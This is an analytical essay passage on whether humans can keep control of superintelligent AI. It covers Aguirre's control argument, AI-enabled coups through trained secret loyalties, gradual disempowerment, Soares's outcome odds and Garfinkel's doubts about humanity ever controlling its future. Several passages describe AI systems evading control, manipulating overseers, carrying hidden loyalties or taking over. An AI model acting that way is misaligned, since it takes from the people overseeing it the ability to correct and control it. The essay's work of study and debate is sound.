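Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, reaches a similar conclusion about builders by another route. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Newsletter November 2025* (2025), he wants to correct the assumption that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain unprecedented power and wealth. In Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025), "meaningful human control" requires people to be able to do five things: understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why they couldn't do this with a superintelligence:

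- Control would set people against something faster, more capable and better at strategy than they are.
- Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would think too fast and too deeply for human supervision to mean much.
- Companies and states in a race have strong reasons to delegate more and to skimp on safeguards.

Aguirre illustrates the problem of speed with a chief executive who lives at one fiftieth of her company's speed. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. In Clark's (2025) retelling in *Import AI 435*, her staff develop well-meaning ways to get round her because they can't stop work every time they need a decision. Clark, who works at Anthropic, finds the analogy quite persuasive.

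The story is persuasive about how a leader loses control of an organisation, but speed alone doesn't determine who keeps control. Shareholders typically vote once a year, so they act far more slowly than the chief executive in the story, yet they can still replace a board. They can do this because courts, auditors and rival managers work at the same speed as the company. People might similarly use fast AI systems to watch other fast AI systems, if they had good reason to trust the systems doing the watching.

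The analogy also doesn't show that the outcome would be bad. The staff mean well, and the company might make more money than it would if they woke the chief executive for every decision. Aguirre accepts this possibility in an earlier essay, Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks.) He writes that a world full of powerful, uncontrolled AI might be good for humans to live in, but that "it wouldn't be our world". That is an objection to losing control even if the outcome is good. To predict that people would also hate the result, he needs the essay's further claim that developers have no method for making an AI care about people, as opposed to knowing what people care about. He compares such an AI to a psychopath who knows how others expect him to behave.

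### If a few people can

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about AI that does exactly what it is told. They note that even dictators need other people, such as soldiers, who can refuse to fire, and officials, who can delay orders. If AI systems could do these people's work, a ruler would no longer need their cooperation, much as oil money can free a ruler from needing taxpayers.

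They describe three ways this could lead to a coup. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. Or a small group could keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or hack into computers. They propose ways to keep any one person from having sole command, such as having developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several groups.

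A coup of this kind requires the AI to obey, the plotters to be well ahead of anyone who could stop them, and armies to hand over real force to machines. The outcome also depends on what the plotters want. Rob Bensinger, who edited and expanded an essay by Soares, expects that after ideal reflection he would want the same things as humanity as a whole. He thinks his selfish wishes would be satisfied almost at once, leaving nearly all the universe's resources for everyone else. If that were true of most people, it would matter much less who seized power. But people who seize power are unusually likely to want things that others don't, and nobody could make them reflect on their values before they acted.

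Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, offer a useful way to describe what has gone wrong in such a case. An AI has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the effects on others. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. They illustrate the difference with two developers:

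- Ted wants a program that screens job applications without racial bias, so he leaves race out of the data. The program picks up race from names, addresses and schools, and makes biased decisions anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment.
- Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. It works, but it also makes politics far more polarised, and when he finds out he changes nothing. This is a failure of social alignment.

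Better engineering could help Ted, who knew what he wanted but gave instructions that didn't convey it. Korinek and Balwit add that an operator can also be wrong about her own goals, or have an AI that turns the right goals into the wrong actions. Mark already has what he asked for, so somebody else has to give him a reason to change, through laws, social norms or market pressure. Korinek and Balwit acknowledge that full social alignment is unattainable because no society has a complete ranking of outcomes, so they aim for alignment with the limited set of judgements that a society can reach.

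Progress on direct alignment can harm bystanders. In the model of a controller and a bystander, the incompetent controller with unpopular aims succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If everyone who doesn't share his aim is glad when he fails, a bystander has a 58 per cent chance of getting what she wants. An obedient AI that raised his success rate to 90 per cent would cut her chance to 18 per cent.

Forecasts of coups carried out with AI seem to conflict with forecasts of uncontrollable AI, since such a coup needs an AI that obeys. A commenter in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* notes that if an AI took over a country and handed it to the person who gave the order, that would be evidence that alignment was working. But the same commenter thinks coup attempts would make it easier for misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust their AI with force and couldn't easily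 use other people to keep it in check.

Who builds superintelligence matters more when the builder is more likely to keep control of it. Suppose most people get a future they want 80 per cent of the time under a decent builder who keeps control, 10 per cent of the time under a tyrant who keeps control, and never if control fails. If builders keep control half the time, replacing the tyrant with the decent builder raises the chance of a future most people want by 35 percentage points. If they keep control 2 per cent of the time, as someone with views close to Yudkowsky and Soares's might think, it raises that chance by 1.4 points.

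With the same numbers, racing can reduce people's chance of a future they want. Suppose that at a careful pace the decent builder and the tyrant are equally likely to finish first, and the winner keeps control half the time. People's chance of a future they want is then 22.5 per cent. Now suppose the decent builder rushes, which raises its chance of finishing first to 80 per cent but lowers the chance that the winner, whoever it is, keeps control to 30 per cent. People's chance falls to about 20 per cent.

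### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of the future even if no AI ever turns on them and nobody stages a coup. They use "alignment" for institutions as well as for AI systems, and make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
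2. People keep them that way explicitly, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads from one system to another. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend its money on changing the law.
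6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

Buying a cup of coffee shows what Kulveit and colleagues mean by implicit influence. Farmers, hauliers and baristas supply the coffee mostly out of self-interest, because the customer has money, and she has money mostly because someone needs her work. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and that pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Almost nobody designed or oversees this arrangement. If employers stop needing workers, workers lose this income unless a government redistributes money to them.

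States could change in the same way. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and AI would also give it better tools for influencing what they think. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive these changes. A firm that insists on human oversight will lose to one that doesn't, so it makes little difference if many managers would rather keep people in charge.

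They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks wealthy on paper. Relative disempowerment could turn into absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while people's share of it falls from 100 to 5 per cent. Their income rises fivefold. But if they used to spend half of it on food, land and energy, and AI companies bid up the price of those things tenfold, the same necessities now take all their income.

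The argument relies heavily on the idea that societies serve people because they need them. Pensioners are a problem for this idea because rich countries spend enormous sums on them after they stop working. They still have some influence through their votes, savings and working relatives, but their case shows that votes and property can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Foreign workers in rich oil states do much of the work but have no votes and little property, and they get far less than citizens do. Keeping property and votes is therefore probably more important than keeping a job. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that workers won those rights when employers and governments needed them, and that nobody has seen how long the rights last once the need has gone.

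Another objection is that if everyone had a brilliant and loyal AI adviser, people should notice the drift early and vote to stop it. But good advice helps less when the problem is collective. The students who stayed on TikTok while wishing it were gone from campus didn't lack information. A loyal adviser might correctly tell each manager to replace her staff before her rivals do, and each government not to tax AI companies more heavily than its neighbours do. Unlike the students, people with such advisers could get help negotiating agreements, but someone would still have to enforce them.

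It is also uncertain whether people would mind relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls. It would be one for someone who wants humanity to direct the whole economy's resources, but a person who wants a good life for her family might still have that, at least until changes in prices or politics took it away.

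### Could people do well without control?

Several writers think people's safety doesn't depend on controlling AI. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should care more that robots obey the law than that they share human values. People already live and trade peacefully with strangers whose values they don't know, because they all rely on the same law. On this view, humans who own shares or land could retire and live off them, as many do now.

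Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 units of food or 1,000 units of software, while a person can produce one unit of either. The AI gives up ten units of software for each unit of food it produces. If it instead trades the person five units of software for one unit of food, it ends up with five more units of software, and the person gets five times as much software as she could have made in the same time.

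This guarantees a gain from trade but not an income she can live on. If the AI can grow a hundred times as much on the land she uses, it will outbid her for that land, which is very good for her if she owns it and very bad if she rents it. The outcome then depends on property law, and therefore on whether AI systems would keep respecting human property. They might, if violating human property rights made their own property less secure. But settlers in many colonies enforced strict property law among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there.

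*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on whether the law should treat AI systems as persons, raises the further concern that a true superintelligence might predict and neutralise any attempt to limit it, or manipulate the people in charge into giving way. Law works on companies and citizens because a court can call on more force than any of them. Hanson's proposal is most convincing for a world of many AI systems of roughly equal strength, which could enforce the law on one another.

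*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents often end up cooperating or keeping out of each other's way, because fighting harms both sides. It concludes that even a misaligned AI would probably do some mix of the two and would be quite unlikely to subjugate or wipe out humanity. This argument is weak because it requires both sides to be powerful. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses historical analogies to argue instead that when a much smarter and better organised party arrives, it rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself, and the weaker party loses its say in what happens.

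Being stronger doesn't always get a country what it wants. Nuclear states seldom get their way by threats, partly because they care how other countries would react. An AI that needed people's goodwill, or had to reckon with other AI systems, might show similar restraint, but only its own values could restrain an AI that needed nobody.

If an AI did share human values, people might not need to control it. In *A new control problem?* (2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm questions whether they should want to. He observes that writers on AI risk tend to treat more control as better, although wanting complete control over another person is wrong. The more a robot resembles a human being, the more troubling he finds the wish to control it completely, at least symbolically. He thinks control over AI may be admirable when it is a form of self-control. He is writing about the ethics of control and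 does not predict whether people would prosper without it.

Some people would be unhappy even with a benevolent superintelligence. *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI* gives autonomy so much weight that, on its view, creating superintelligent agents, even aligned ones, would probably be a kind of existential catastrophe. This is close to Pettit's view that a person who depends on a kind master isn't free. People who value autonomy this much have a reason to want control, but their view isn't evidence about whether other people would be content.

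Relying on shared values also has a practical problem. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people would find it hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, leaving aside whether it would want to follow them. If ants could instruct humans, they might ask for sugar and a dry nest. They couldn't ask for anything that depends on ideas they don't have, so a well-meaning human would have to guess. A superintelligence that wanted to help people would also have to guess, and people might not be able to tell whether it had guessed right.

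### Soares's odds for different controllers

Few forecasters have put numbers on how the future depends on who controls it. Soares did so in Soares (2022), *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, while warning that his figures were rough and unstable. He sorts outcomes into seven categories:

| Category | What it means |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | The future realises at least 95% of its potential value |
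| Weak Utopia | Worse than that, but at least as good as a reachable universe full of flourishing human civilisations, with far less pointless misfortune than today |
| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as a reachable universe full of lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than that, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
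| Unconscious Meh | The same, but with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows |

He then expects the future to go best, by a wide margin, if it is shaped by humans with a superintelligence that pursues what they would ideally want, and worst if it is shaped by a misaligned AI that humans built. In between, he places futures shaped by humans who somehow never build a superintelligence and by aliens with one of their own.

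For humans who never build superintelligence, he gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, that aliens or an alien-built AI will eventually overpower them. His full breakdown is:

| What happens to unaided humans | Soares's estimate |
|---|---|
| Aliens that evolved naturally overpower them | 50% |
| A misaligned AI that aliens built overpowers them | 30% |
| They keep control of their part of the universe | 20% |

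The split between the aliens and their AI roughly follows from his guess that a third of advanced alien species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He thinks people who are left alone would probably do fine.

Soares is therefore pessimistic about unaided humans mostly because of aliens. Suppose that humans who keep control reach at least "Pretty Good" 90 per cent of the time, aliens who replace them do so half the time, and misaligned AI built by aliens never does. Combined with Soares's breakdown, these invented figures give unaided humans a 43 per cent chance overall, or 90 per cent if there are no aliens within reach. His evidence for aliens, which he calls weak to moderate, is that humans seem to have appeared fairly early in the universe's history.

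Soares expects misaligned AI to lead by default to "a valueless wasteland", which he calls Unconscious Meh. An example is a universe full of tiny molecular shapes that mean nothing to anyone. In his estimates, "~0" means a chance of less than 0.5%. Someone could reasonably give misaligned AI much better odds of turning out well if they thought that training on human writing leaves an AI with values fairly close to human ones, or that it would care about people a little. Even slight concern might be enough for it to leave humanity the Earth. This future would still be one of Soares's two "Mehs", because the rest of the reachable universe would go to waste, but it might be just what most of the people living in it wanted.

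Part of the gap between Soares's best and worst cases comes from how he defines them. In the best case, people have solved every problem of aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want. In the worst, the AI isn't aligned with what they would ideally want. An AI that faithfully obeys a dictator or a well-meaning government with poor judgement has direct alignment in Korinek and Balwit's sense but falls short of the best case. The comparison therefore shows how much Soares thinks good aims matter, but it provides little information about human control by itself.

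Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* disputes the common view that outcomes are effectively all or nothing and depend only on alignment. MacAskill (2025) goes further in *Better Futures*, arguing that work on improving futures in which humanity survives deserves attention alongside work on preventing extinction and AI takeover. If he is right, a wide range of outcomes lies between Soares's extremes, and which one occurs depends in large part on what the people or machines in control are trying to do.

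### Has any generation controlled the long-run future?

Nearly all these forecasters write as though humanity controls its future and could lose that control. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that humanity ever had it. In *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, he looks back ten thousand years and notes that nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that states, slavery and strict social hierarchies should follow. Nobody chose the modern world either. He thinks no generation can choose what comes long after it as long as groups compete strongly or societies drift at random.

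In Barry's terms, past generations had almost no decisiveness over the distant future, and whatever they would have liked about it came about by luck. So Garfinkel suggests replacing the phrase "losing control of our future" with more definite worries:

- Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives.
- Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in.
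- Humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and take control of its future for the first time.

These do not always occur together. He observes that the people in the film *The Matrix*, who unknowingly live in a simulation run by machines, may have no less control over the distant future than hunter-gatherers did, though they have far less control over their own lives. Any of the three could also happen with AI systems that do roughly what their users intend. The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed because of politics, not the bomb's design, and an attempt to govern AI could fail the same way.

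One reader replied that misaligned AI might destroy humanity's potential to control its future, even if nobody has yet used that potential. Another argued that AI will inevitably take control, so shaping that transition is humanity's first and last opportunity to steer. The reader acknowledged that this claim is stronger and therefore less likely to be true. Garfinkel points out that missing the opportunity is a loss only if the generation that took it would have chosen a better future than chance and competition would have produced.

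Readers also asked whether AI would make values drift further than they would have anyway. One quoted Hanson, who sees no reason for people worried about this to focus on AI, because human culture can already express a very wide range of values and he expects AI systems to start out in social roles close to those of humans. Garfinkel disagrees, because human biology pulls people towards certain values and an AI need not have the same tendency. But he doesn't think changes in values have driven most of history. He guesses that if technology and the economy had stood still, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did. One reader suggested that culture matters too, since vegetarianism is much more common in India than in China, and Garfinkel agreed that this was a good example.

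Garfinkel's point weakens the argument that lacking control of the long-run future must be a disaster, since people have never had that control and many now live well. But it is less reassuring about AI than it might seem, because past societies relied on human farmers, soldiers and rulers, and collapsed if they failed to keep enough of them alive. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this need to keep people alive.

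Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready when it comes. Its researchers think people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it. Even a delay would require rivals to hold back together for more than a decade.
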